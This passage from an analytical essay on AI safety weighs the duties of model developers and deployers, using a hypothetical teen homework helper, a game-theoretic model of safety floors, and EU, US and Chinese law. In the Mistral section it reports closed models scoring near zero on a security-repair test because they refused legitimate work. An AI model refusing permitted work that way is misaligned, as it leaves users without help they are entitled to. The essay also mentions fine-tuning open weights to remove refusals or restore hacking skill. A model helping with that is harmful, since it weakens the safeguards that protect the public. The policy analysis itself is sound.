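Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points), and 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download. Moonshot said it aimed only to keep open weights from extending the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it judged that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier welcomes the comparison as a rare one but points out that outsiders can't check it, because the test is internal.

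The comparison also leaves out what happens after release. Someone could train the downloaded model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed, and the 90.5% score is a rough guide to how much capability they might restore. Malicious fine-tuning would measure this directly. OpenAI's study estimated how capable a determined downloader could make gpt-oss, which is more useful to know than how much the removal weakened Moonshot's model, because nobody can recall released weights.

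OpenAI and Moonshot both relied partly on comparisons with models already available. This makes sense for a single release, because a model weaker than those available gives an attacker little new. But if every developer does this, each release can be slightly more capable than the last, and over many releases, models can reach a level of capability that no developer would have approved in one step.

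Outside testers can examine a model after it becomes available through a paid interface and before its weights are public. Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, published their tests of it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated attack on a network of about 20 computers, which the testers estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, which the testers considered the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June, reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. Eleven days is enough for a preliminary result but leaves a developer little time to retrain the model if the result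 is bad.

### Leaving moderation to the deployer

The European company Mistral released a preview of its Mistral Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and published the weights later that month. Mistral presents deployers' control over moderation as an advantage. It argues that refusals built in by the developer can block legitimate security research or stop a company from responding to an attack, while open weights let organisations do this work "under their own policies". It cites a test in which models must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. The comparison supports Mistral's argument about refusals, but it can't show which model is most capable.

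When it announced the weights, Mistral reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public benchmarks, more than any other open model it tested. That figure applies to the weights before anyone alters them. The rate will be different if a security company or a criminal fine-tunes the model to refuse less. The figure also covers only cyber requests, so a company building a tutor would still need test results for self-harm.

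Before releasing the weights, Mistral gave government authorities, cybersecurity companies and other vetted partners a version with reduced moderation. This was a sensible test because that version was closer than the public preview to what a downloader could have. But Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) that Mistral kept training the model for three more weeks. In that time, its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. As with changes made by a deployer, this extra training means that results from early October apply to the released weights only if the tested behaviour stayed the same.

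Mistral also offers a separate guardrail model for deployers. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, describes a filter small enough to run on a single graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. The deployer writes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this message encourage someone to skip meals?", and can add a definition of unsafe content and instructions on how strict to be. The filter gives the answers "yes" and "no" a raw value each, a and b, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

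score = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If "yes" is ahead by 2, the score is about 0.88. The deployer decides which scores lead to a block or human review. Mistral argues that no single set of harm categories can suit every product, because the same text may be fine in a security tool and harmful on a mental-health service.

Mistral describes the score as calibrated, which means about 90% of the messages scoring 0.9 should be violations. That percentage depends on how common violations are, as does the share of a filter's blocks that are correct. If the score is calibrated on a set in which half the messages are violations, a message scoring 0.9 in that set is nine times as likely to be harmful as harmless. If only one student message in 1,000 is harmful, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%, not 90%. The homework company would have to set its own limits using messages from its students.

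OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard returns written reasoning, which may help a human reviewer, but a single score is quicker to produce and easier to adjust. CDT and Data & Society praise Meta and Google for providing more than a filter with their open models. Meta published guides to responsible use, safety tools and test data. Google published a toolkit with advice, content filters and software for examining how a model works. The test data may be the most useful part for a small company, which can install a filter in an afternoon but would need much longer to write good test prompts.

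Partnership on AI divides the work between the developer, which provides the documentation and tools, and the app maker, which adds filters for its own use, keeps testing and monitors for misuse. It acknowledges that the app maker's work can be demanding for small organisations. They can't do it well without knowing what the developer tested.

### What the developer should hand over

Partnership on AI asks developers to disclose how they tested a model, what they found, and the tests' limitations and gaps. Developers should also give deployers the intended uses and steps for reducing risk. CDT and Data & Society also want developers to warn deployers that the developer's assessment may not apply to the deployer's product and that changes to the model can weaken its safeguards. For the homework company, all this could fit on a page. The entries below are invented.

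| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure rates by hazard | Self-harm: 6 harmful answers to 1,200 prompts. Disordered eating: 18 to 600 |
| Conditions tested | English, single messages, no system prompt, no tools, model version of 3 November |
| Safeguards assumed | Trained refusals on, the developer's filters off |
| Known gaps | No prompts written by teenagers, no long conversations, little recent slang |
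| Changes that require new tests | Fine-tuning, new tools, a new system prompt or filter, users under 18, a model update |

Counts are more useful than percentages because the company can calculate the uncertainty from them. The rate is 3% for disordered eating, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9% to 4.7%, and 0.5% for self-harm.

Separate rates also let the company adjust for its own users. Suppose that in a general chatbot, a tenth of the requests in these two categories concern disordered eating. The combined failure rate is 0.75% (0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.5%). If half of the students' requests in these categories concern disordered eating, the rate rises to 1.75%. The company couldn't calculate this if the developer had published only the combined rate. The adjustment assumes that students' messages within each category are as hard for the model as the test prompts, and the entry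 on known gaps gives the company a reason to doubt that assumption.

Deployers should also tell the developer what they learn. If the homework company finds that its model misses a new slang term for self-harm, the developer could add the term to its next test, and every other deployer would benefit. Partnership on AI recommends clear feedback channels for app makers. It also suggests that websites hosting open models check whether the documentation is complete and the testing appropriate. This could stop poorly documented models from spreading, though Partnership on AI warns that reviewing each upload would be difficult for projects that change often.

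A list of gaps can help attackers as well as deployers. If the developer reports that the model fails on a certain kind of disguised request, the homework company learns what to test, but attackers also learn what to try. A developer that sells access through an interface can limit such details to identified customers who agree to keep them confidential. A developer that lets anyone download the weights has no complete list of customers, so any warning that reaches all its deployers will also reach attackers.

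## Who should answer when safeguards are left to deployers

Suppose a student tells the homework helper, in slang that appeared last month, that she wants to hurt herself, and the helper gives her harmful advice. The developer had tested the model on little recent slang and said so in its documentation. The homework company read the documentation but didn't test any slang itself. The filter's maker had trained it on older messages. Each of the three can truthfully say that the other two could have prevented the harm.

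This is an example of the problem of many hands: when many people and groups contribute to an outcome, it is difficult, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for it. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, credits the idea to the political theorist Dennis Thompson. The problem also exists inside each company. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes how a developer's staff train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a measure they chose, such as average accuracy. Whoever chose that measure may have affected the answer the student received without thinking about teenagers. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that blame can fall on the model itself, which protects the people and institutions behind it.

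In a study cited by Brown, David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI practitioners, who consistently acknowledged harms but thought that dealing with them was someone else's job, almost always elsewhere in the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) connects this attitude to modular design, in which each supplier may take responsibility only for the component it controls.

Good records can show what each company did, but not how to divide the blame. The student would have been safe if any one of the three companies had done more, so it makes little sense to say that each caused a third of the harm. Each may be fully to blame for its own failure, and one company's fault doesn't reduce another's. But someone still has to decide how much compensation each company pays.

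### The case for putting developers first

A developer can test a model once for every company that builds on it. Suppose 400 companies build products for teenagers on the same model, and a good set of self-harm tests, written with clinicians, costs $50,000 to create and run. If each company commissioned its own tests, together they would spend $20 million on largely the same work, and they still couldn't retrain the model to fix the problems they found.

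A flaw in the model also reaches all 400 products at once. In 2022, European civil society groups quoted by Brown argued that moving all obligations to downstream companies "would make these systems less safe", because those companies are likely to lack the skills and access to change anything. The groups still wanted deployers to arrange human oversight and test the system for their own use.

Deployers may not know what to guard against. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks appear only when components from several suppliers interact. The supplier's secrecy is a good reason to put duties on developers. In the other two cases, the developer may know as little as the deployer, so someone has to test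 the finished product.

Another argument concerns fairness. Developers earn money from the products built on their models, and they decide whether to release those models. Small deployers have little power to negotiate, as Brown says is already the case with cloud services. A developer could therefore use its contract to make the eight-person company responsible for risks that the company has no means of finding.

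Critics object that a developer can't foresee every use. The developer couldn't have foreseen the outdated chemistry worksheet in the homework company's files, but any developer of a general chatbot can expect teenagers to ask about self-harm. Deployers might also become less careful if developers carried all the duties. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, warns that deployers might use AI recklessly because "it was certified by the provider". That is a good reason to give deployers duties too, without relieving developers of theirs.

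The burden on small developers is a more serious objection. Three people who fine-tune an open model for legal advice can't pay for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. If every developer had to run the same tests, only the largest companies could release models. The required tests could instead depend on the model. If a large developer has already tested a clearly more capable model, a small team could rely on those results for dangerous capabilities, then test whatever its own training changed, including whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Teichmann similarly suggests that a small fine-tuner might document the model's limits and test its narrower use, while the original developer makes the fundamental improvements. A small team with one of the most capable models has a weaker case for lighter testing, because its model could do as much damage as a large company's. A public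 body could pay for the tests, but somebody would still have to run them before release.

### "AI safety is not a model property"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) that most questions about safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into revealing information or installing harmful software. The email may say only that a project is due and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harmful part is in the attachment, which the model never receives. The request looks the same as one for ordinary office work, so the model could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails. The criminal therefore doesn't need a jailbreak, and neither does a propagandist spreading disinformation,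 who can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse, such as email scanners, belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. They also mention students who cheat, since a model lacks the context to determine whether an essay is homework. A homework company has that context and can rule out essay-writing in its system prompt, while a developer that trained the same rule into the model would frustrate its other customers.

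McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering examines a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather.

The argument is convincing for phishing, but it covers less than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to many other failures, such as accidents and bias. Even within misuse they make exceptions, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. A girl with an eating disorder who asks the homework helper for advice isn't misusing it. Hardly any context would make it acceptable to encourage her to skip meals, so a developer can sensibly train the model not to. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more broadly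 that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes care.

Some of the evidence is also dated. Narayanan and Kapoor cited their own joint work from that period, which found that open models added little risk in cybersecurity. That finding is hard to extend to an open model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their advice to use red-teaming as an early warning of what attackers will be able to do has held up better. Developers can give the earliest warning because they have the model before anyone else.

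This position asks a lot of small deployers, but a company that can't make a chatbot safe for thirteen-year-olds arguably shouldn't sell them one.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs that harmful uses impose on society, because developers profit from the beneficial uses. Their main claim, about where defences work, leaves open who should pay for them.

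### The cheapest avoider of harm

Economists who study accident law often recommend charging a loss to the cheapest avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

Which party is the cheapest avoider depends on the harm. Retraining the model to recognise new slang might cost the developer $100,000, or $250 for each of its 400 deployers. If each deployer would otherwise spend $2,000 on its own solution, the developer is the cheapest avoider. But the homework company might spend $500 to check its chemistry worksheets, while the developer would have to inspect every customer's files.

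Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A reviewer checking an account's history may have hundreds of requests to judge from, while a model has to accept or refuse each request as it arrives.

The party that can prevent harm most easily isn't always the one that should have to. A parent who read every message on a student's phone might prevent some harms more easily than either company could, but few people would hold the parent responsible for the helper's advice. The principle also works badly when prevention takes two companies. If the model has to recognise the slang and the homework company then has to alert a trained adult, holding only one of them responsible leaves the other with no reason to do its part.

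### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

Teichmann divides duties among companies according to four principles. Applied to the homework helper, they give something like this:

| Principle | Developer | Homework company |
|---|---|---|
| Control: who can change what causes the harm? | Training data, trained refusals, the decision to release | System prompt, choice of filter, age checks |
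| Foreseeability: who could expect it? | General dangers, such as self-harm advice or malware | Dangers particular to teenagers doing homework |
| Benefit: who gains from the product? | Fees from many deployers | Subscriptions from students' families |
| Capability: who has the skills and resources? | Researchers, computing power, a version without refusals | Contact with students and schools |

The developer should retrain the model to fix the slang problem, because it has more control over the model and is better able to change it. Both companies could have foreseen the problem, and the homework company may hear new slang first, so the homework company should test for new slang and report what it finds. Dividing the work this way is fairer than giving all of it to either company.

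The principles can conflict, though. A developer that gives away a model's weights can't control how people use them and may earn nothing from them, but it probably has more expertise than most people who download them. Teichmann attributes the EU's lighter duties for open models to this loss of control. Once a model is public, some obligations become impractical, and the burden moves to whoever deploys it.

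That reasoning works for duties that arise after release, such as watching for misuse, but not for testing before release, when the developer still has full control. If publishing the weights removed the duty to test, a developer could save money by choosing the one form of release that nobody can reverse. Open developers have a fair complaint if they must pay for expensive tests of a model that brings in no revenue. Matching the amount of testing to the model's capability would address much of that complaint, because a weak open model would need few tests.

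### A game between a developer and a deployer

A safety duty placed only on deployers can also change what developers do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this effect with a game-theoretic model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares such a duty to a rule that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers might then do fewer checks of their own.

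In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer first raises safety from zero to b₀, at a cost of c₀b₀². The deployer then raises it to b₁, at a cost of c₁(b₁ − b₀)². Because these costs grow with the square of the improvement, each further improvement costs more than the last. The product earns r × b₁ in revenue, which the companies share. Each company's payoff is its share of the revenue minus its own costs.

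Take r = 4, equal shares, and c₀ = c₁ = 1. The payoffs are:

developer: 2b₁ − b₀²

deployer: 2b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

We can solve the game by starting with the last move, which is the deployer's. Each unit of safety that the deployer adds brings it 2 in revenue. If it has already added x, the next small improvement costs 2x per unit, so it stops at x = 1, whatever the developer has done. The developer can predict this, so it expects a payoff of 2(b₀ + 1) − b₀², which is highest when b₀ = 1. Final safety is 2, and each company gets 4 − 1 = 3.

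Now suppose a regulator sets a floor of 1.6, which the deployer must reach or leave the market. If the developer invests nothing, the deployer would like to stop at 1 but has to continue to 1.6. It spends 2.56 and earns 3.2, so it still makes 0.64 and stays in the market. The developer gets 3.2 at no cost, compared with 3 before, so it invests nothing and safety falls from 2 to 1.6. The deployer spends more than twice as much as before, but it adds only 0.6 more safety, which is less than the 1 the developer has withdrawn.

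| Rule | Developer's safety, b₀ | Final safety, b₁ | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Deployer must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Deployer must reach 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and deployer 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The floor reduces safety only when it is set between 1.5 and 2. In that range, the developer stops investing and safety falls from 2 to the floor. Below 1.5, the developer would earn less than 3 by investing nothing, so it carries on as before and safety stays at 2. Above 2, the rule makes the product safer, but at the deployer's expense. With a floor of 2.4, the developer invests just enough to keep the deployer from leaving, and the deployer makes no profit.

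Floors of 1.2 for the developer and 2.4 for the deployer produce the same safety and leave both companies better off than they were without rules. Each adds 1.2 at a cost of 1.44 and receives 4.8 in revenue, for a profit of 3.36. They couldn't reach this result by promising to invest 1.2 each. Once the developer had done so, the deployer could add only 1 and earn 3.4. The developer would then earn 2.96, less than the 3 it earns with no agreement. It would expect the deployer to break the promise, so it wouldn't invest the extra 0.2. The rule works as a commitment device because each company can count on the other's contribution.

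Regulating both companies isn't enough if the developer's floor is too low. With floors of 0.2 and 1.6, the developer would do the minimum and get a payoff of 3.2 − 0.04 = 3.16, so safety would still fall to 1.6. Floors can also be too high. In this example, the companies can't both break even if the final safety level is above 8. They earn the most together with floors of 2 and 4, which give each a payoff of 4.

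### How far the result applies

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor for the deployer alone will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some. The danger is greater when the developer takes a larger share. If it received a quarter of the revenue in the example, only floors between 1.75 and 2 would backfire. Negotiation doesn't remove the problem. The researchers solved 49,686 games in which the companies invest in both safety and performance, and found floors that backfired under all three bargaining rules they tried. In a later draft, they show that a floor for the developer alone doesn't backfire.

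In the game, revenue rises with safety, which requires customers to notice safety and pay for it. If customers couldn't tell a safe homework helper from a dangerous one, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, and a safety floor for the deployer couldn't reduce safety. A floor is therefore likely to backfire mainly for harms that the market already gives companies some reason to prevent. Parents would notice if a helper swore at their children, but they have no easy way to learn how often it gives harmful advice about food.

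The game also assumes that a regulator can measure safety exactly and enforce the floor, but real benchmarks are much less precise. A regulator might measure only part of what matters, and the companies could then meet the floor by improving that part and neglecting the rest.

Laufer and colleagues also assume that a unit of safety from the deployer is as good as one from the developer. The homework company can add a filter, but that can't replace the developer's tests of a helpful-only model. In the game, a deployer also can't make the model less safe, but in practice fine-tuning sometimes does. They acknowledge this and leave it for later work, along with competition among several deployers.

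Adding more deployers strengthens the case for testing once. Suppose the developer sells to ten identical deployers that don't compete, and the same safety work serves them all. Without rules, the developer would raise safety to 10, compared with 1 for a single deployer, because each improvement earns revenue from ten products. But if a rule required each deployer's product to reach 10, the developer would gain by cutting its own contribution to about 5.5, and the safety of the finished products would fall from 11 to 10.

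The largest omission is the people who might be harmed. Neither payoff includes a student's injury, so "better off" in the game means only that the companies earn more. The numbers also have no units, so a regulator can't use them to decide how strict a real rule should be. Laufer says the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether audits, taxes or liability would work best. But it gives regulators a reason to check whether developers have cut their own testing after a rule is imposed on deployers. He also criticises debates about which single company is best placed to prevent harm, because they ignore how the others will respond.

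### Measuring, preventing and compensating

People disagree partly because they use "responsibility" for three different duties: measuring harm, preventing it and compensating the people it injures. The company best placed for one may be badly placed for another.

The duty to measure harm falls most clearly on the developer for the model and on the deployer for the finished product. It applies whether or not the developer publishes the weights or makes a profit, because without measurements neither company knows what it needs to prevent. But the developer doesn't have to run every test itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have little incentive to search hard for misuse they can't stop, because if they found it, they would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that people could use for attacks. They want outside testers to lead this work, but caution that a few funders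 with similar views paid for much of the early evidence on biological risks. A developer could pay for outside tests and give the testers the access they need without having any control over what they publish.

Whoever controls a safeguard that would work has a duty to prevent harm, and several companies can have this duty at once. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives harmful answers to 3% of prompts about disordered eating. Publishing the figure fulfils its duty to measure, but it still has to retrain the model, restrict its use in products for teenagers, or justify doing neither. A company that uses the model in a homework helper and has read the figure has to add a suitable filter or keep the helper away from the subject. Neither company can excuse itself by saying that the other should have prevented the harm.

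As Teichmann notes, the fines in the EU's AI Act don't directly compensate anyone who is hurt. A family shouldn't have to establish how responsibility is divided among several companies before it receives any money. One arrangement would let the family claim the full amount from any company whose failure contributed to the harm, then leave the companies to divide the cost. They could agree by contract in advance how to divide it, although a small deployer might have no choice about the terms.

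Under this arrangement the developer would often pay first, because the eight-person company might not have the money. Developers could fairly complain that they were insuring every careless deployer. They could refuse to supply companies without safeguards, but they would recover little from one that had gone bankrupt. Compulsory insurance for deployers would help. If 400 deployers each paid $5,000 a year, they could fund one $2 million award annually. But equal premiums would make careful companies pay for careless ones, so an insurer would need test results for each finished product to set a fair price.

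## What the law requires before release and after harm

A developer that follows the rules on testing a model can still lose a lawsuit over harm the model causes, because separate laws govern compensation. The EU and China require some developers to test before release. California, New York and Illinois mainly require disclosure and let the developer choose the tests. A family seeking compensation after an injury would rely on product liability or negligence law. The EU's new product liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

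### The EU requires tests but sets no pass mark

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't name a test or a score that would prevent release.

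The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, requires a developer that signs the Code to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. The developer compares the results with limits it has set and justified in its own safety framework. If the risks exceed those limits, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Measure 3.2 of the chapter calls for evaluations of the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects. These must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which few safety benchmarks can reveal. Appendix 3.1 requires enough scientific rigour that results hold outside the test and other testers could reproduce them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires testers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods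 and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A developer that tested only through its public chat window, with refusals switched on, would fall well short of this standard.

Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer is exempt if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

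The chapter covers models rather than finished products, but developers following it must consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model. A developer that sells to tutoring companies must therefore take tutoring software into account when it assesses its model. However, every signatory must assess only four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. Bad food advice that reached millions of teenagers might qualify, but a single harmful answer would not.

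The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model, order a recall, or fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must show in some other way that it complies.

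The homework company may benefit most from a more modest duty, which requires developers to document their models' capabilities and limits for the companies that build on those models. This duty applies even to models without systemic risk, although the Act exempts some open models.

### When fine-tuning makes a customer a provider

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider itself. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

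Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the limit at 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The homework company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 5,000 essays of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. That takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10⁷, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a millionth of the limit.

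The homework company therefore doesn't take over the developer's duties, even if training on the essays has weakened the model's refusals. A regulator can easily check computing power, but it is a poor guide to how much a modification has changed a model's safety. So the rule can leave no one with a clear duty to retest a fine-tuned model's refusals.

As the maker of a finished AI system, the company must still make sure students know they are dealing with an AI. If the helper also evaluates what students have learned and uses the results to steer their lessons, the Act may class it as high-risk. The company would then have to test the system and manage its risks, under rules that follow a separate timetable.

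### Three US states require disclosure

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), share much of their wording. All three cover "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

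| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| Report at release, all frontier developers | Intended uses and restrictions, among other basic facts | The same | The same |
| Report at release, large developers | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | The same | The same, in machine-readable form |
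| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours. The penalties in the table apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to publish a basic report.

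None of the three laws prescribes a test or lets an official block a release because of a bad result. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach". But a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework promises an uplift trial before each release and the developer skips one, the state can seek a penalty. A developer that promises only "appropriate evaluations" has much less to violate, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. New York may limit this by requiring developers to describe their methods "in detail", words that California's law lacks.

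Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit will make it harder for a developer to hide a broken promise, but it measures compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

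These laws also cover only catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. A flaw that led to one injury in each of 100 tutoring products wouldn't meet the definition. A developer could comply with all three laws without testing for self-harm.

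The timing of the report does help deployers. Under these laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to another company to use, modify or combine with other software. The developer therefore has to publish its report by the time the homework company gets access, even if no student will use the product for months.

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the bills to regulate frontier developers. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which large developers would hire federally licensed organisations to audit them. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*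 (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so only Congress or a court could override these three laws.

### China sets numerical requirements

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment before the public launch of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must also file with the internet regulator. A company that only calls a model that another company has already filed goes through a lighter registration.

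The standard for these assessments is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), in force since November 2025. Its main requirement is that at least 90% of a model's sampled answers contain none of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, intellectual property infringement and danger to someone's physical or mental health. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation in May 2026.

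An appendix describes the test:

| Part of the test | Questions in the bank | Questions used | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

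Providers are supposed to update the question banks every month, which makes it harder to train a model on a fixed test. They must also have a process for repeating their safety assessment after important updates to the model.

The standard's 90% threshold applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a developer can't meet it by relying on a customer's filter. The standard also requires service providers to screen users' messages as an extra layer. None of the EU or US rules separates the model from its guardrails so clearly.

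The pass mark is an average over all 31 risks, so a model can pass even if it fails every question about one of them. The bank must contain at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 for danger to health. If a bank of 2,000 questions had only 20 on health, failing all of them would lower a model's score by just one percentage point.

It is also unclear how strictly China applies these numbers. The standard is officially a recommendation, and the appendix with the test sizes and refusal rates is "for reference". But the drafters wrote it to support the filing process, so a developer that ignored it might struggle to get its service approved. The translators question how enforceable its stricter measures are while Chinese companies compete fiercely.

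### Product liability in the EU

None of these rules would provide money for a student's treatment, but in the EU her family could seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the family must prove that the product was defective, that the student suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which could cover an eating disorder.

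The directive treats software as a product, so the homework company is a manufacturer. The model and the filter are probably components, because the definition includes digital services that a product needs to function. The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the finished product defective. The family could therefore sue the developer as well as the homework company, even though the family has no contract with the developer.

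A court would first have to decide whether harmful advice counts as a product defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information, such as the content of e-books. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information. The family would reply that the newspaper printed one mistake, whereas software that keeps giving dangerous advice to vulnerable users is malfunctioning. The family's argument seems stronger for a product sold as a tutor for teenagers, since the directive requires courts to consider the needs of the intended users. No ruling under the new rules has settled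 the question.

Test records could decide such a case. Once the family has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows the defect or link is likely.

In most circumstances, a developer can escape liability for a defect if nobody could have discovered it given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what could have been known, not on what the developer knew, so a developer gains little by avoiding testing. If a few hundred messages in current slang would have revealed the flaw, a developer that never sent them can't use its ignorance as a defence.

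A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market, becomes a manufacturer too. Someone who downloads open weights and trains the model to stop refusing requests would probably qualify. A company that uses the developer's fine-tuning service is a harder case, because the developer arguably kept control. The modifier isn't liable for defects in parts the modification didn't affect. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may protect a volunteer who shares a model but probably not a company that releases weights to attract customers.

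If several companies are liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies then divide the cost under national law.

### Negligence and defective design in the US

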